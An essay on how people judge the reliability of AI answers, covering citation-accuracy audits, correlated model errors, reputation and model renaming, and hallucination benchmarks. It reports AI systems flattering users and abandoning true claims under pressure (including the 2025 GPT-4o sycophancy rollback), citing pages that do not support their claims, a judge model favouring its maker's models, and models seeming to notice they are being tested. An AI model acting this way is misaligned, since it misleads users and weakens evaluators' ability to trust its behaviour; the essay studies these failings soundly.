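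Surprisingly, participants who didn't see the answers often rejected the bad adviser's claims without becoming warier of the adviser. In the experiment behind the last two rows, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted only 48% of a bad adviser's false claims, compared with 81% of a good adviser's true ones. According to the theory of Sperber and colleagues, someone who rejects a speaker's claims should also come to trust the speaker less, as with Lucy and the 22-year-old doctor.

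Mercier's optimism was most convincing where people get quick and clear feedback, and these results suggest the same is true of AI. But people often ask a model because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether it was right. The dot experiment also used a fixed pattern of confidence that was easy to exploit once people understood it. A provider's update can change both a model's accuracy and its confidence, and users then have to learn the new pattern.

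The public can also get used to a new source without getting better at judging it. Magnus recalls that early worries about Wikipedia faded partly because people stopped raising them. But Wikipedia's editors also adopted policies that made it harder to introduce misinformation.

### Is an AI a speaker or an instrument?

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that it is a mistake to judge AI as a speaker at all. A friend who lies to us betrays our trust, while a car that fails to start only disappoints us. He argues that an informant can deserve the kind of trust we place in friends only if she says what she believes. One of his examples, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but they might well feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it.

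According to Pritchard, current AI systems can't meet this condition because they don't understand what they write, and so can't believe it. That would make them more like thermometers than liars. His evidence includes strange errors, such as when an image system describes one picture correctly but fails on another that looks identical to us. He also notes that models usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. He takes this as a sign that they were indifferent to the truth, rather than confused or lying.

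Neither observation settles whether models understand. Unfamiliar errors show that a system works differently from us, but it could still understand some things in its own way. A withdrawal is also poor evidence that the withdrawn claim was false, because models withdraw true claims too. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary version of their model was accurate 60% of the time, compared with 82% for a version instructed to put accuracy first.

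The best-known reply to claims like Pritchard's is based on a study of the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on written records of games and found good evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. If a model can learn about a board from notation alone, it might learn about the world from text. Magnus answers that a chatbot learns from everything people write, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, so any such representation is only a small part of a model of how people talk, and other associations can override it. This is a good reason to expect errors, but a system can still represent something even if it does so unreliably. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about understanding.

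For a hearer, though, whether the speaker understands matters less than whether its answers are good. The creationist teacher doesn't believe what she says, but her pupils still learn about evolution. Pritchard also argues that AI fails even as an instrument. A parachute that opens 99% of the time can still be untrustworthy if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. In his view, knowledge requires a source that could not easily have been wrong. Someone who concludes from the odds that his lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he doesn't know it until he sees the result in a reliable newspaper. Pritchard thinks AI answers are usually right but could easily have been wrong, so someone who simply trusts them doesn't gain knowledge, though he can by checking them.

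How easily an answer could have been wrong surely depends on the question. A good model is unlikely to get the capital of France wrong, but when Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday, it gave three different dates. So Pritchard's conclusion seems too sweeping for easy questions. It is more convincing where the answers to easy and hard questions read the same, so users can't tell which questions are easy.

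An AI that answers well on what we already know may still be unreliable on the rest. We can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water and then trust it in between, and people do something similar with experts, asking about what they already know before relying on them for more. But Magnus found that ChatGPT, when asked directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, replied that it had no information. When it was first asked about a related argument, which it often explained well, it went on to write several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. The good explanation may even have led to the bad one.

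A language model's answer can change with what the user expects, unlike a thermometer's reading. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research on seven families of models in which a user's statement of a mistaken belief led the model to agree with it 64% of the time on average. A user therefore has to consider how his own question may have affected the answer, as he would with an employee who is eager to please.

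Treating AI as an instrument doesn't remove the question of motives either. A butcher's scale has no interests, so a customer who suspects it is really suspecting the butcher, who does. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser had been wrong every time thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that it had been instructed to mislead them. In fact, it had been instructed to do so, and could have answered correctly otherwise.

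The same researchers also tested something closer to an instrument reading, where some participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct, without reasons or conversation. They adopted the model's wrong answer to the last question 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation. But on the earlier questions, participants who didn't see the correct answers accepted false readings about as often as true ones (32% and 25%), whereas those who had a conversation accepted far more true claims than false ones. The model's explanations made it more persuasive, but they also gave people something to check.

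## Can people trace and cross-check what an AI tells them?

People who can't tell whether an explanation is right often check it by asking where it came from or by asking somebody else. Both checks are harder with a language model, because its answer may have no original source and a second model may make the same mistake.

### An answer without a first teller

Suppose a patient asks how long his rash will last, and a friend and a language model both tell him two weeks. The friend may have read it in a leaflet or heard it from a doctor, and if she remembers which, he can check with that source himself. The model learned from an enormous number of texts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models store information about the world in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each text changes many of these numbers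 slightly, and the finished model contains no record of what it learned from which text. Its answer might reflect a textbook, a hundred forum posts and an advertisement for skin cream, or it might be a claim that nobody ever wrote.

Unlike a hadith, an answer composed from training text has no chain of tellers to examine. The patient can ask the model for its source, but the model composes the reference the same way it composed the answer, so the cited source may not exist.

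Web search restores part of the chain. The system looks for relevant pages, and the model writes an answer from them, with links. The patient can then follow a link to a page that may name its author and sources. But the links aren't a full record of what went into the answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research by Strauss and colleagues showing that the pages a system visits can differ from the pages it cites.

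### Do the links support the answer?

Invented references have got lawyers into trouble, but most citations now lead to something real. Whether the page supports the answer is a separate matter, which several teams have checked. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), researchers gave three open models unsolved questions in biomedicine. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten models from five companies. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed what four assistants told them about the news. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union.)

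| Study | What the researchers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real sources | 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly, 16% not at all |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations | 31% distorted the cited page |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in Google's summaries | The cited pages didn't support 11% |
| EBU | 2,709 answers about the news | 31% had a significant sourcing problem |

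The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with the page it cited. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, which is an easier test. They also left out pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media, so some of the claims they couldn't trace may have come from those pages. The cited pages contradicted a claim, or conflicted with one another about it, in only about 4% of cases.

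Citation quality also varies widely between models. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, one of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku models distorted 12% of the pages it cited, but 30% of its citations were to unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but distorted 42% of the pages. A reader who looked only at the website names would have preferred GPT-5's answers, although it misstated pages more than three times as often.

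The broadcasters' figures are the oldest, from May and June 2025, and Google's Gemini accounts for much of the problem. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the others. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references it saw as "ceremonial citations", which look like thorough research but don't support the claim. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first study. The British fact-checkers Full Fact later tested several chatbots on 22 questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They found that many answers were accurate but that the chatbots were still inconsistent about attributing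 claims to sources.

Even a genuine link may not lead to anyone who knows whether the claim is true. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini based part of its answer on a Wikipedia page that it didn't link to. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Another AI may also have written the linked page. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent American news articles. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software to look for AI-written pages among the pages that four AI search engines cite.

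### What users do with an answer

Links help people check an AI's answer only if they open them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey across nine countries in which 64% said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and only 21% because it was more reliable than other sources. But 75% of those who had asked it factual questions trusted the answers. Google's summaries cite a median of eight pages, and someone who wanted a quick answer is unlikely to read them all.

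Many people seem to judge the answer by the name on the link instead. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, found that trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Both of his articles draw on a survey of 1,000 people in Britain for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable. If the finding is right, people are vigilant towards the wrong party, because a newspaper's good name is no reason to believe that a model has reported its work correctly. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether Google's summaries represented them faithfully.

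Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect. Biswas and Lin call a pair qualifying if the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it, and 368,644 pairs qualified.

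Their software found language invoking an authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but an explicit web address in only 1.33%. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address. When a person checked a small sample of the answers the software had flagged, only about two thirds did invoke an authority, which would lower the share to about 21%. Even then, about 16 answers would invoke an authority for every one that contained an address.

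Users may have seen more sources than these figures suggest. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations lack the separate source lists that the Perplexity and Grok ones have, and some date from 2023. Counting every kind of link or source left in the records raises the share only to 1.46%.

Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the qualifying answers. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and as challenging if it called the answer wrong or proposed another. A language model labelled the replies. A person reviewed 200 replies with each label and confirmed 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

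An answer's wording had little to do with whether users asked for support or objected. Expressions of uncertainty shifted them towards asking, but only by about 6% overall and 26% in conversations about technical problems. The differences between conversations were much larger. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers.

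It is hard to say whether 28.7% is a lot, because nobody has a comparable figure for conversations between people. Michaelian suggested that people seldom question one another closely because it is rude, and manners should matter less with a machine. The logs also leave out most of the checking that could reveal a false answer, because they don't record clicks or anything users looked up elsewhere. Someone who reads the cited page, finds that it supports the answer and moves on counts as accepting, just like someone who believes everything. Users who discover that the answer is false and never reply don't appear at all.

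However, some of the checking the logs do record is weak. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, and it may back down even when it was right.

### Whom do people blame for a garbled report?

An assistant can damage a newspaper's reputation by attributing a false claim to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini wrote that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of climate change. None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's staff couldn't find where the statements came from, apart from interviews with experts. Norway's NRK found links to its own website for articles that had never existed, which might make readers think NRK had quietly deleted them.

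The BBC and Ipsos asked 2,000 British adults who was to blame for such errors (*Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 2025). About 20% blamed the technology, 18% the AI provider and 13% the news organization. But 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible, and did so fast enough that the researchers classed their agreement as instinctive. According to the EBU, 42% said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

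Whom people blame also seems to depend on the mistake. In discussion groups with 36 people, participants tended to blame the AI for a wrong date. When the error changed the meaning of a story, for instance by presenting an opinion as fact, they were more inclined to blame the outlet.

The BBC has an interest in this finding, and people may not behave the way they said they would. Most respondents also didn't hold the outlet responsible. But blame from even a minority matters to an outlet that had no part in the error. Like the victim of a false rumour, it loses standing however honest it has been. Blaming the outlet also does little to discourage the next error, because the outlet didn't write the answer.

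### Asking a second AI

A user who doubts one model's answer can ask another model, much as a car owner can ask a second mechanic. The second mechanic's agreement adds little if she copied the first one's opinion. Models can make the same mistakes even without copying one another, because companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

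Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of getting a four-option question right, and they give the same answer. If models chose among wrong answers at random, the shared answer would be right 75% of the time. If they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, the shared answer would be right only about 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% for one model alone.

Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Because better models make fewer mistakes, users will less often see two models agree on a wrong answer, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by asking another model.

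Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem for open questions, which can have thousands of wrong answers. One model gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and anyone who compared them would have known it was guessing. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, even though agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

A second system that searches the web may be more independent if it finds different pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites a 2026 study by Grossman and colleagues in which Google's ordinary search, its AI summaries and Gemini used largely different sources. But Seo and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to cite similar kinds of source. So switching companies is likely to help more than switching models within one, as long as the two answers don't rest on the same page. Users would have to look at the links to check this, and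 people often fail to take a shared source into account.

### Letting an AI do the checking

Users can also give an AI the evidence and ask it to judge, and AI systems are good at some versions of this task. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

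These falsehoods were already in circulation, so fact-checkers may have published corrections for the chatbots to find. A checker that can rely only on its own knowledge is less dependable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It especially inflated the scores of models from its own company.

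A checker may also fail to use what it knows. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics. For example, it might claim to have measured the share to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, which is over 50 times more precise than a sample of that size allows.

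When given this claim alone and told to review the statistics, the models identified the error at least 95% of the time. But no model caught an error in marketing data more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every sound claim they were given, so an objection alone was not a sign of an error.

In the chat, where the models had to make their own estimates, they rarely used this ability. Impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Some models noticed the problem and went along with the source anyway. In one case, the other sources put the figure at about 82%, and an analyst with impossible statistics put it at 49%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "something seems off" about the analyst's numbers, then estimated 52% to 55%.

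Pradhan and Goley then tried warning the models. A general instruction to think critically had almost no effect. They also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows how far each model's estimate moved towards the source, from 0 (it followed the others) to 1 (it followed the source), when no other source agreed with it:

| Model | Impossible statistics: before → after the checklist | Valid statistics: before → after the checklist |
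|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

After the warnings, the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 hardly marked down the valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that warnings produce blanket scepticism therefore seems too harsh, although every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. In practice, though, someone who could write such a checklist would already know what was wrong.

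A simpler check is for the user to take a claim out of the discussion and have a model compare it with the page cited for it. Xu and colleagues and Seo and colleagues used language models in much the same way in their audits. When people reviewed 100 of the verdicts in the study of Google's summaries, they agreed with 98. But this check shows only whether the claim matches the page, so the patient with the rash would still have to find out whether the page was right.

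## Can an AI system earn a reputation?

Instead of checking the page himself, the patient could ask friends whether the model had given them good advice. People often choose doctors this way, and it works because they can say which doctor they saw and what happened afterwards. Gossip about a car dealer likewise depended on hearers who could recognise him, compare their experiences and take their business elsewhere. People who use AI can take their business elsewhere, because several companies offer similar services, but they have more trouble recognising a particular model and comparing their experiences of it.

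### Who is the source?

A friend who says "ChatGPT got my dose wrong" has named a product. She might equally blame the company, the model that wrote the answer or the persona it wrote in, and each version of the warning would mean something different:

| A warning about | Covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, such as OpenAI | Everything the company offers | Large differences between its models |
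| The product, such as ChatGPT | Whatever model answers through it | A change of model |
| The model, such as GPT-4o | Every version released under that name | Updates that change how it behaves |
| The persona, such as a named tutor | A role and manner set by written instructions | The same model at work under other names |

Even a single model name can cover different versions and settings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks the same model separately at each effort level, which sets how much computation it may use on an answer. Some entries also list a second model as a "fallback", so one name may cover the work of two models.

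Reputation attaches most naturally to the provider, because it lasts, decides what to release and can lose customers. Its name, though, is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is reliable. The exact version of the system would be a better guide, but users often can't see which version they have, and the provider may replace it before anyone has learned much about it.

### Starting again with a clean record

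A bad reputation restrains people only if they can't easily get rid of it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can easily shed one, as on much of the internet. It describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and the last group to hear from her believed she was dying of AIDS.

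In their mathematical model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up how a player has behaved under his current name. If names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by punishing each cheat for one round. The cheat gets 2 instead of 1, but in the next round he has to accept a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. That leaves him worse off, unless he is more than 50% likely to have left the game by then.

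If new names are free, a player can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The remedy is for established players to treat newcomers poorly until they have a record of their own. Changing names then hurts as much as the punishment would have, but honest newcomers suffer too. Friedman and Resnick proved that when there are many players and a few of them are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

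People may care about a pseudonym's good name even when they could drop it. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that the desire for esteem still restrains people who use pseudonyms online. A language model probably doesn't desire esteem, so this restraint would have to work on the people who build and sell it.

A provider can start again by giving its next model a new name. It can also put a different model behind a trusted name, which the woman in the support groups could not do. Friedman and Resnick mention a 1999 model by the economist Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones. A name is then a weaker but still useful sign of skill. An unannounced model update has a similar effect, except that the same company stays responsible.

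New AI models don't seem to have to earn people's trust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted the AI adviser from the start and mainly learned to trust it less. A few of the 63 students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) thought that newer models hallucinate (make up false answers) less. If many people think so, a new name may even be an advantage.

The students had a point, because a new version can be much better than the last. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led a new test of factual reliability, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that hallucination rates remained high. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the gains of Google's latest model partly to fewer hallucinations. Anyone still holding the old model's record against the new one would have been out of date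 within a year. Replacing a model is often an honest improvement, but it makes the track record less useful even if the provider wasn't trying to escape it.

Frequent replacement also leaves each user little time to learn how reliable a version is. If a system is updated five times a year, each version lasts about ten weeks, so a user who checks one answer a week would check ten. If a tenth of the version's answers were false, about 35% of such users would find no errors. A thousand users who pooled their checks could estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

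Users are also slow to change their minds. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images. As participants saw how it performed, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They also carried their opinions from one task to the next. An accuracy estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next.

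The researchers think a rational user would judge an AI's reliability afresh for each task. That seems too strict, since skill at one task is usually some evidence of skill at another. But a student who has had an essay corrected well by an AI has learned very little about whether it knows which hotels are still open.

### Comparing private answers

Pooling experience is difficult when people get their answers alone. Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that private, personalised chats are replacing public debate and weakening people's ability to correct errors together. A false claim in a newspaper reaches thousands of readers, and one who knows better can write in. When the same claim appears in a private chat with a model, the only reader may be someone who asked because he didn't know.

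Even two friends who compare notes on a model may not have used it under the same conditions. Its answers can change with the wording of the question and with what the product remembers about the user. OpenAI found that this memory made flattery worse in some cases. The company also tests new versions on a small number of users while everyone else has the old one. If one friend gets good advice and the other gets bad advice, they can't easily tell whether the question, the memory or the version was the cause.

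One bad answer is also weak evidence that a model is unreliable, because every model makes mistakes. If one model is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, a single wrong answer only doubles the odds that it came from the worse one. To tell them apart, people would have to count correct answers too, which hardly anyone gossips about.

Deliberately looking for a chatbot's faults may not help people judge whether to trust it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 Americans held 551 conversations with a chatbot to find out whether it gave problematic or unfair answers. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and on the whole they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Failing to find a fault is some evidence of a sound system, but only if the searcher would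 have recognised one, and these participants were poorly equipped to uncover faults.

### What users do report

Some users do make their experiences public in app reviews. For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They used software to pick out the reviews most likely to complain of false or senseless output. Two researchers then read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucinations. Of those 350, 38% complained of wrong facts, 25% of nonsense and 15% of invented details. One user said a travel guide had called Paris the capital of England, and another said a recipe app had made up a spice called "solar-salt".

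Almost anyone would notice these mistakes. A plausible but wrong dose is more dangerous and much less likely to appear in a review, because the user has to discover the error first. A reputation built on reviews may therefore suffer more reliably from silly errors than from serious ones.

The confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI without reporting hallucinations. False answers probably lower apps' ratings somewhat, but the method exaggerates the gap because the software gave extra weight to reviews with low ratings. The study also doesn't show how common such reports are. Its estimate of 1.75% comes from dividing the 350 confirmed reports by about 20,000 reviews that passed an earlier filter, but the researchers read only 1,000 of those.

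Reviews also stay with the app when its developer changes the model behind it, so ratings of the old model count for or against the new one.

Users had much more effect in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the rollback followed widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. The flattery was a big story by then, and Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

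OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

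Users therefore seem to have encouraged the flattery through their private ratings, as well as exposed it by comparing answers. Someone who rates an answer alone sees only that it praises his idea, and may think the idea deserves it. Once he learns that the model praises everyone's ideas, he can no longer take the praise as evidence that his is good.

Flattery was unusually easy to gossip about because users across the service encountered the same fault within days and needed no expert knowledge to recognise it. Factual errors, by contrast, are scattered over millions of different questions. OpenAI was also monitoring how people used the model, so it isn't clear how much the complaints hastened its decision.

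OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations. The restored model was still called GPT-4o, so a user who had heard the complaints couldn't tell from the name whether they still applied.

### Does blame reach the right system?

A reputation encourages care only if people blame the system that went wrong. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 studies of government decisions with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely a person was to do so. The average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm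 and 4.8 for the person, on a scale from 1 to 7.

This seems to happen because people think algorithms are all much alike. In another study, some participants read that different contractors had built the states' systems and that the systems had little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.6 and the second person 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants without that information gave ratings of 5.3 and 4.4. Knowing more about AI in general had no effect.

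These studies date from before ChatGPT, when most participants would have known such systems only from the news. Later experiments found similar effects. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that when one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use unrelated ones.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied wrongdoing rather than error. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that installed harmful software on office computers as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant had no name. Its misdeed lowered participants' opinion of chatbot assistants in general if it was a chatbot, and of human assistants in general if it was a person, by about the same amount. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant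 was called Ezal, and participants rated all AIs or all humans. The misdeed lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but didn't change their opinion of humans when Ezal was a person.

None of these studies tested the most relevant case, in which a well-known chatbot gives a false answer and users then judge its competitors. People who use several chatbots may distinguish between them better than participants who read about an invented one. But giving a chatbot a name wasn't enough to stop blame from spreading to other AI systems.

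Kim and colleagues found that language models share many of their mistakes, so it is reasonable to spread some of the blame for a falsehood across providers. But this weakens each provider's incentive to be more careful than the others. Suppose a discovered falsehood causes a loss of 100 units of trust, and people discover one in five. A provider that bears the whole loss can expect to lose 20 units for each falsehood. If the loss is split equally among five providers, the careless one can expect to lose only 4, and so can each of the others, however careful they are.

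People can also identify the right system but misjudge its abilities. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the summary of a study which found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so they read too much into its failures at tasks they find easy and its successes at tasks they find hard. A model that gets a simple sum wrong may therefore earn a worse reputation than it deserves, while one that solves a difficult problem may be trusted too much on medical advice.

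### Test results instead of gossip

Unlike ordinary users, testers can put the same questions to every model, compare the replies with known answers, and count successes as well as failures. A published score is a kind of track record that doesn't depend on users noticing errors.

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test measures how much models know and whether they admit ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) in November, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These are clear differences that a reputation could track.

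Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 4% of the other 40 and gives about 2 false answers. The other guesses on 59% and gives about 24. About 3% of the answers a user gets from the first model would be false, compared with 28% from the second, although both models know the same amount.

Real models differ in how much they know, so the rate can mislead on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's ranking for the share of questions answered correctly. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on one of the firm's lists, at 1%. A user who wants answers needs to know both the rate and the share of correct answers, and the firm advises choosing a model according to the task.

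A single overall ranking hides this. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and the version it introduced in October gives only 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucinations. If that part of the score rises by one point for each percentage point the hallucination rate falls, cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would raise a model's total by less than 3 points out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index even though it guessed on most of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

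Tests also need updating, because models may have seen published questions during training, and a good score on those can reflect memory of the test. In October, the firm removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience, along with those that had become too easy. Private tests and held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. This makes scores harder to inflate, but outsiders have to trust the firm's questions without seeing them.

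AI providers publish their own test results and can change them later. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of the published figures for its Astra model and continued to change others after the launch. Such changes may be honest corrections, but readers can judge them only if the old figures remain available. Some models also show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, so their results are a weaker guide to how they behave with ordinary users.

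It is unclear whether many users know about such figures. Some reach the press in simplified form. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, though Artificial Analysis had measured a lower rate for Argon, another Google model. Users who do see the figures may not act on them. In the nine-country survey that Simon described, users gave speed and ease as reasons for using AI far more often than reliability, and someone who chose a chatbot for its speed has little reason to study its hallucination rate.

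### Lasting names, incident records and audits

Test results and complaints help only if people know which system they apply to. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose secure digital credentials for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human input. A credential could state the agent's developer or owner, the version of the model it runs on and the model's main training data. Agents would also keep standard records of what they asked one another and how they produced their answers.

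A credential identifies an AI system but doesn't show whether to believe what it says. If the credential changed completely with every update, each version would start with a clean record, but users wouldn't notice when the provider replaced the model if the credential never changed. A two-part name would avoid both problems. One part would permanently identify the provider and be linked to the record of everything the provider had released, and the other would identify the exact version.

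Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar scheme for people, in which an independent body gives each person a single permanent pseudonym for each kind of activity, such as taking part in health forums. People can then keep their real names secret but can't escape their record. AI providers have much less need for secrecy than someone with a stigmatised illness, so a lasting identity should be easier to justify for them. The privacy risk is to their users. Marchal and colleagues warn that governments or others could carry out surveillance using detailed records of who made what and on whose authority.

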